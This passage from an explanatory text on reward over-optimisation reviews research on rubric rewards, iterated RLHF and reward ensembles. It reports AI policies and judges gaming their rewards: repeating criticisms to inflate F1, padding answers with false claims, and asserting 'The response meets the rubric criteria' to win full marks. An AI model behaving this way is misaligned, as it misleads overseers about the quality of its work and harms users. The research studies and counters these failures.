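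The experiment did produce over-optimisation elsewhere, in the training of the judge itself. The proxy reward was how well the judge matched the human critiques, and Wang and colleagues report two ways in which judges exploited this reward.

At first, the reward was recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to list a huge number of criticisms, so some were bound to match. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on benchmarks fell.

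The researchers switched to a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's own points that match:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a reviewer made two main points, and a judge lists ten, including those two. Its recall is perfect, but its precision is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. The researchers required an F1 above 0.5, so the judge would get no credit for its critique.

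After longer training, the judge got around this too, by repeating the same criticisms. Its answers became extremely long, and its reward for matching critiques rose while it picked the right answer less often. Repetition could raise the reward if the program that compares critiques counts each repeat as a new match. For example, a judge that makes one matching point and three others has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.33. If it states the matching point six times, six of its nine points match, so its precision rises to 0.67 and its F1 to 0.57.

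Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the comparison program to check for repetition first. This fix addresses an exploit they had already noticed in a reward built from human-written critiques.

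## Do written scoring criteria hold up when a model is trained on them?

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for a good answer. Developers write it before training starts, unlike a critique, which a reviewer writes after reading an answer. During training, a language model called the judge checks every answer against the list. Training on rubrics reliably raises rubric scores, but in experiments published in 2026, part of that gain came from the trained models exploiting the judge's mistakes and gaps in the list.

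### How a list becomes a reward

Each prompt usually has its own rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label every one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the credit by avoiding the fault. If $c_j$ is 1 when the judge thinks an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

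$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a missed antibiotic tablet, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the tablet on remembering | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to skip it if the next is almost due | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says not to take a double dose | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
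| Suggests asking a pharmacist if unsure | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **1.00** |

Answer B meets every criterion, but it is worse than Answer A. A is three sentences long, while B fills two pages and wrongly adds that anyone who misses a tablet must start the whole course again.

The developer could add a pitfall, "contains no false statements", with a weight of 0.9. The rewards would then be 0.92 for A and 0.77 for B if the judge detects the false statement. If it doesn't, B would still get 1.00.

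So a rubric can fail in two ways. As before, $v$ is an answer's value to people and $\hat r$ is its reward. If $s$ is the score that a flawless judge would give using the same rubric, then

$$v - \hat r = (v - s) + (s - \hat r)$$

The term $v - s$ comes from an incomplete or badly weighted rubric, and $s - \hat r$ comes from the judge's errors, so a better judge reduces only $s - \hat r$.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, and nobody had to choose numerical weights. But a developer can no longer see how the judge arrived at the mark.

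### Who writes the criteria

Some rubrics record what people value. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses criteria written by physicians. In one conversation, a user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on easing the strain and improving posture, and loses 5 for not telling the user to seek help if symptoms such as numbness develop. These criteria are values elicited from physicians, not patients.

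Language models write most of the rubrics that researchers use for training, because expert time is expensive. The criteria in RubricHub, a large collection used in several of the experiments below, are generated automatically from reference answers. For a question about how temperature affects the pH of water, one criterion gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water is not always 7. The requirement is sensible, but no person was asked to provide it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes a similar point about AI judges, which train the policy towards one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

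Gunjal and colleagues compared the two sources directly. They trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others using the physicians' criteria.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, with no reference answer | 32.0% |
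| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics matched physician-written ones, even on a test that physicians wrote, but only when the model could see a reference answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from the knowledge in that answer. Rubrics written without one beat showing the judge a reference answer by only 0.3 points, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better.

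In the main experiments, which used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% compared with having the judge mark answers without a rubric. They also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing, because a policy can't raise its multiple-choice accuracy by writing longer answers. On HealthBench, the language model GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and marked the test, so a policy that had learned to write what GPT-4o-mini marks highly would have scored well too. These comparisons also measure only finished policies, so they don't show how long quality would have kept improving.

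### When the judge is too generous

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a study to separate the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on RubricHub criteria for medicine and science. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

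A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers again with the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it mostly erred by giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%.

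The researchers then measured how much of each policy's progress was real. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

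| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of what the policy appeared to learn late in training was worthless by the panel's grading. The policy's HealthBench score, which GPT-4.1 assigned using the physicians' criteria, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Larger policies didn't solve the problem, as the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini still climbed by about 25 percentage points with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

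The judges made much the same mistakes in all four runs. In 36% of the 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In about 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, and in the rest it accepted a related idea in place of the exact one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

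People took part only in checking the judges. Medical and science experts marked roughly 3,200 criteria in each field, on answers from older GPT-4 models. On a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with the experts, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This supports treating GPT-4o-mini as the weaker judge. But the panel matched the experts no better than GPT-OSS-120B did, so when those two disagree, it isn't clear that the panel is right.

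### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Marking every criterion with three expensive models is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without it:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

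Each $\ell$ is an average log probability per token. If the answers average −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.4. As the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

In all four runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, even after the panel's score had begun to fall, so it did not indicate when the panel's score had peaked.

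This signal can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out, because it uses answers written to the rubric as the ideal. With the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, but by then the policy had developed a different problem.

### Winning on the rubric and losing overall

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric by comparing answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without.

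With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of majority votes, which leaves out ties, gives 86% and 82%.) When judging without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
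| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

After training, the policy's answers resembled Answer B in the antibiotic example. They had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

The likely reason is that the criteria mostly reward including content. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for "absence" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. This is roughly what the theory of omitted attributes predicts when content earns reward and brevity doesn't. But the evidence is correlational, and the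 researchers didn't test the explanation by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

The judgement "without a rubric" was not entirely neutral either. The judges were instructed to rate conciseness before giving an overall mark, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Some of the fall in the overall rating may therefore reflect those instructions. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, though language models judged that too, and no person compared the two policies' answers.

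The overall rating fell less with a better judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. But the policy had still trained on RubricHub's model-written criteria, so the result doesn't show whether HealthBench's physician-written criteria, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, would hold up better in training.

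### Claiming to meet the criteria

A policy can also raise its score by asserting that its answer is good. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a common two-stage training method. A smaller model first learned to imitate answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with the language model Qwen3-32B as the judge.

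One science prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy described a derivation without giving one, wrote that its answer was "at least 7000 words long", and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave the answer full marks. A different policy wrote out formulas for the same prompt and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers as containing claims of this kind. The researchers had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged answers again, with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. The policy's average score across all answers, flagged or not, fell from 0.830 to 0.404. With better instructions, the same judge could therefore recognise most of the empty answers, and by this stricter standard more than half of the original score was undeserved.

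By then the reward had also stopped being useful for training on 41.2% of prompts, because all eight of the policy's answers to each one received full marks and the rubric score didn't distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues' own method had hardly any of this problem. In place of the imitation stage, the smaller model wrote its own answers and the larger one supplied probabilities for each next token. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged 1.7% of answers, and the average score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suggest that the imitation stage may have taught the first policy to make such claims, because the larger model had been told to maximise its rubric score. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they removed this instruction, the policy learned a different trick, writing outlines with directions to the reader such as "provide a quantitative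 example". Marking those again reduced the average from 0.677 to 0.362.

No people took part in this evaluation. The keyword search may also have missed some empty answers, in which case even the lower scores are too high. Stricter marking prevents only the tricks described in its instructions.

### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) tries to make any single trick less rewarding by leaving a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step. A policy that has found an easy way to look "well organised" earns nothing for it whenever that criterion is left out.

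The reinforcement learning method they used has the policy write 16 answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. All 16 must therefore be scored on the same criteria at a given step, or their scores wouldn't be comparable.

Randomly hiding criteria makes some answers' leads less dependable without changing which answers lead on average. Suppose two answers are each 1 point ahead of their group, the first because of a single criterion and the second because it is 0.1 points ahead on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both lead by 0.5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of 0.16. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore gives the policy a noisier signal than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this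 as intuition and don't claim to have established it as the mechanism.

Policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the proxy reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied a gold score on other benchmarks, one of which used physician-written criteria. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy showed the usual pattern of over-optimisation. In medicine, its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score on the same benchmark climbed to 72%.

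| Field | Criteria hidden | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were nearly equal, so dropout mainly helps developers who can't afford to find the peak and stop there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks.

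Dropout, which randomly hides some criteria during training, works less well when criteria are similar. If two criteria both reward clear structure, and each is independently hidden 50% of the time, both are hidden together only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and this version did better in both fields at every model size. Hiding too many criteria also hurts performance. With 60% of criteria hidden, the gold score in medicine late in training was half a point lower than with no dropout.

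These results come from one training run per condition, with a language model as the gold judge and no human raters. The gold judge marked answers against the benchmarks' rubrics, so a fault those rubrics don't mention would not have lowered the score. Dropout may make a policy less able to exploit the listed criteria, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the list.

### Finding the gaps in the list

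Other methods try to improve the criteria themselves. A 2025 paper by Rezaei and colleagues, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, uses comparisons between answers to update the rubric during training. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, Rezaei's team argues that a rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. *Chasing the Tail*, also from 2025, focuses on high-scoring answers, where errors in the reward do the most harm. Once most of a policy's answers satisfy the rubric, as with the antibiotic answers A and B, the developer needs criteria that separate the best answers from others that also score well.

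RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rubric Armor* in October, looks for the gaps before training begins:

1. A language model writes a bad answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion.
2. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that it has a serious fault.
3. A third model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, without damaging the other criteria.
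4. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no change.

In one of the paper's examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the system adds a criterion to catch the error.

On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out actual bad answers. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

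They then trained three policies on each kind of rubric. The table shows each policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1 and adjusted for answer length.

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Written directly | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| RubricArmor | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

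RubricArmor came first for every policy, but for Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three, it was less than a point ahead of rubrics written in a single step. Because the gains remain after adjusting for length, Yang and colleagues call the gains "indirect evidence" that the rubrics are harder to exploit. The evidence is indirect because the paper's main experiments compare trained policies without tracking a gold score during training, so they don't show whether quality would peak later than with ordinary rubrics or fall more slowly afterwards.

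No humans helped write these criteria or judge the trained policies. A language model selected which faults were serious enough to repair, so any fault it missed stays in the reward. A policy in training also tries far more answers than an attacker with seven attempts. An attacker might try an answer that places Paris in Asia, but would be less likely to try one that merely claims to be 7,000 words long.

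## Does collecting new feedback during training prevent over-optimisation?

Developers can't foresee every kind of answer that training will produce, so in iterated RLHF they collect new feedback as the answers change. After each round of training, they ask people to compare the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

Suppose an answer of $x$ hundred words is worth $4x - x^2$ to its reader. The best length is then 200 words, and an answer of 400 words is worth nothing. The starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words. People comparing these answers prefer the longer ones, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and training pushes the policy to 400 words. In the second round, people compare answers of 300 to 400 words and prefer the shorter ones. A reward model that learns from both rounds should put the best length between 150 and 300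 words, where every answer is worth at least 3 out of 4.

If the developer threw away the first round of feedback, the reward model would learn only that shorter is better, and the policy might cut its answers to almost nothing. A third round could then push the answers back towards 400 words. New feedback corrects the reward model on the kind of answers the policy gives now, but the policy can still move to other kinds, where the reward model may still be wrong.

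### Feedback at the start and feedback throughout

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind today's RLHF, already collected feedback during training. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games while the policy and the reward model kept learning.

The researchers also tried collecting every comparison at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. This version used as many labels as collecting comparisons throughout training did, and in both cases a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels. Neither having fewer labels nor mistakes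 in labelling therefore explains the failure.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) applied the idea to chatbots with up to 52 billion parameters. The team split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. The reward models agreed at first, but later in training the one not used to train the policy gave lower scores than the other.

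Bai and colleagues thought their reward models had been trained on too few good answers to rank them reliably. They therefore used their best policies to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they collected data from several versions of the policy at once to keep some variety.

To check that the benefit didn't come from extra data, the researchers trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other combined about 15,000 of those comparisons with about 15,000 comparisons of answers from best-of-n sampling and 15,000 of answers from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence from real people that comparing better answers helps, although only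 a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies.

The new rounds didn't make the reward model fully reliable. As the updated policies trained, crowdworkers' preferences still failed to match its predictions.

Some gaps also come from the question labellers answer. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two answers, to find the chatbot's weaknesses. The data showed what to avoid but not what a good reply looked like, and some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Asking the same question about newer answers would not have fixed this. The researchers planned to ask for the best answer instead.

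Companies now rarely run RLHF as a single pass, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the systems that have used several rounds.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how over-optimisation changes between rounds of RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward.

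In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds and compared several ways of carrying information from one to the next:

| What carries over | Options |
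|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward model | The latest one; the average score of all of them; their lowest score; a single model with averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | The original one; the previous round's; a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies |

Pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable combination. With each round, the gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at a given divergence. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whichever options the researchers chose.

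Part of the remaining problem did not show up in average scores, which reveal little about the few answers a proxy rates most highly. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled the two rewards to the same mean and spread and compared their full distributions. The distributions became more similar early in each round, then less similar as the policy moved far from its starting point.

### Fresh data or more data?

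Pooling gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons and the first only 1,000, so the improvement could have come from the extra data. Two other options, including one that used only the latest comparisons, kept the number at 1,000. With the first reward model, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, neither fixed-size option led to this collapse, so fresh comparisons helped even when their total number didn't increase. The latest-round result is a little less certain than the others because it comes from four training runs instead of eight.

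Few developers would let a policy move that far, and Stiennon's main policies stayed well short of it. Pooling helped at smaller distances, mostly between 50 and 200 nats. It probably helped by adding more data, because the fixed-size sample covered the same four rounds and did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Leaving out the early rounds did much less damage here than in the example about length.

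Wolf and colleagues didn't test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, so we can't tell how much better it is for a developer with a fixed budget to spread the same labelling over four rounds. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons doesn't reduce the labelling cost, since the developer needed the earlier ones to train the policy that wrote the latest answers. Bai's comparison of equal-sized datasets also leaves out the cost of earlier labelling.

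### Recovering a policy that has gone wrong

Restarting each round from the original policy worked better than continuing from the previous round's policy, even though restarting discards everything the policy has learned. A policy that continued over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same data selection method, policies that restarted improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference partly to long training making a policy's answers so similar that there are few differences for a better reward model to reward.

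Blending the previous round's starting and final policies worked better. Average performance rose steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but blending didn't recover the runs that had over-optimised most severely. Stopping a round early or keeping an undamaged copy of the policy is therefore safer than relying on the next round to repair it. Similarly, when Ye and Benton retrained a reward model on scores alone, the policy over-optimised again soon after every update.

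### Why more rounds may not settle the matter

Ideally, the process would reach a reward model that doesn't change when the developer trains a policy against it and collects new labels. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition. In the example about length, changing the reward from slightly favouring long answers to slightly favouring short ones changes the length of the highest-scoring answer from 400 words to zero.

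Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even strengthen the errors a policy exploits. The policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns, so they affect future rewards as well as present ones. A policy that took this into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

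Here $r$ is the current proxy reward. $I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if the output $y$ had slightly more weight in retraining, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the policy's average reward. For an overrated output, a correct label lowers future scores, so the second term is negative. If such an output scores 5 points now but would lower the policy's reward by 3 points after retraining, its effective reward is 2. Ordinary iterated RLHF ignores the second term and uses the full 5 points as the reward.

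In the researchers' small experiments, this failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what is really valuable. In the example about length, a reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word must favour either the longest answers or the shortest, so no number of rounds will lead the policy to 200 words.

Gauthier and colleagues propose a penalty that restores the missing term, and report that it prevented the failure in a language model with about a billion parameters. Their proofs assume that the reward model has a single best fit to its data, which neural networks generally don't have. Wolf's results improved over four rounds without this penalty, so retraining doesn't always make things worse.

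### Doing without new labels

A cheaper defence is to train several reward models on the existing labels and distrust any answer they disagree about. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, tested this with five reward models that learned from the same comparisons but started with different random settings. The researchers combined the five scores by taking their average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average:

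| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suspicious | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In this invented case, the average still favours the suspicious answer, while the two cautious rules favour the ordinary one.

The set-up followed Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but in some experiments the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Best-of-n sampling with the cautious rules did not over-optimise with up to 12,500 samples. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain average still over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

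In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance. Most of these runs stayed below 150 nats, so they don't show what would happen under heavier optimisation. According to the title of a later paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Wolf and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

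An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. In the example about length, all five reward models would learn from the first round that longer is better, and would probably all give a 400-word response a very high score. New comparisons would reveal the mistake.

Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds of iterated RLHF into ensembles. These models were trained on different data, which might have made them more useful together. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging their scores worked no better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, using either the average or the lowest score came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons, but both methods required running every reward model during training.

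Another option is to retrain the reward model on the old labels, without collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by giving more weight to comparisons of answers that the current policy is likely to write. But if the original policy never wrote a 400-word answer, the old data has no comparisons of such answers to reweight.

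Developers can also limit how long they optimise against a learned reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model with no new annotation, puts RLHF last for this reason.

### Fifteen versions and real users

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe repeated rounds on a much larger scale in *CharacterFlywheel*. Between January 2024 and April 2025, they built 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared answers, and Meta tested new versions on randomly chosen users for a week at a time.

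Each new batch of comparisons was added to the old ones, and the reward model was retrained on the combined set. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators about answers in saved conversations from 2024.

| Latest data in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
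| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Without new data, the September reward model's accuracy in live conversations fell from 61% on its own batch to between 50% and 51% on later ones, little better than guessing. Retraining restored most of the accuracy without harming performance on older batches. Users and the product also changed over these months, so changes in the policy may explain only part of the decline.

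Regular retraining didn't prevent over-optimisation. Version 12 beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model trained on user conversations, when 50% to 65% was normal. It won only 43.7% according to a second reward model, trained on internal conversations. Its use of emojis also rose sharply. In the test on real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then decided to keep the win rate according to the first reward model below 65%, which in effect added an early stopping rule to iterated RLHF. The next three versions improved engagement again.

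New feedback did help with some specific faults. The reward model favoured English answers even when users wrote in Hindi, so the researchers collected extra comparisons to correct this bias and also changed other training data. On a difficult test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

A separate randomised test compared a policy trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations with one trained on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts raised engagement per active user by 10.6%. This supports keeping the training prompts up to date, but it doesn't test the effect of new labels.

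These results come from real people, but they measure how much people used the product, not whether the reward model captured their values better.

### The cost of asking again

Human feedback was cheap in the first experiments. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. But someone reading 240 words a minute would need over eight minutes to compare two 1,000-word answers, so four rounds of 1,000 comparisons would take more than 550 hours.

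Each comparison in later rounds also tends to provide less information, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Bai's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, but on only 67% of comparisons between answers from RLHF policies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, detecting a gap of 1 unit between two answers at more than twice the standard error takes about 15 comparisons, while detecting a gap of half a unit takes about 63.

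A simulated labeller avoids the difficulties of human labelling. In Wolf's experiments, the gold model applied the same standard in every round. Christiano's contractors worked at uneven rates and sometimes disagreed. In the Atari games, training on their labels often worked only as well as training on 40% fewer labels generated from the game's score.

Human disagreement can also make it hard to tell whether a new round of feedback has worked. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each answer pair in a set. When they tested reward models against one randomly chosen annotator's verdicts, training on the new labels hardly changed accuracy, which stayed at about 59% to 60% for models that scored each answer separately. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

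Mistakes that labellers share are more serious, because training tends to find answers that exploit them. Bai's reward models scored a polished answer about US presidential elections, which wrongly said there were 270 electors, far higher than an admission of not knowing. The researchers had written the wrong answer, and they suggest that the reward models may have scored it too highly because it was unfamiliar. New comparisons would correct this mistake only if labellers knew that there are 538 electors. Otherwise, each round would add more comparisons favouring confident wrong answers, and retraining would strengthen the reward model's preference for them.

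## Does feedback improve when people see the consequences first?

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they have acted on it. If a chatbot tells a traveller that 40 minutes is plenty of time to change planes, the traveller may give the answer a thumbs-up and miss the connection a week later. The traveller was rating a forecast of how the advice would turn out, and the chatbot's answer had shaped that forecast. Collecting new ratings in every round of training wouldn't help, because people would still give them before seeing the consequences.

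This is a form of label error, and training can increase it by making answers look better to people without making them more valuable. Showing people the real or simulated consequences of the advice before they judge it might reduce this error.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A similar problem arises when the consequences already exist but the judge can't see them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such judges. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $o$ the part the judge saw, and $G(s)$ the true value of $s$. The judge has to guess the rest, so they value what they saw at

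$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

where $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability they give to $s$ after seeing $o$. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with $\bar G$ in place of the true value, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns to maximise how good things look.

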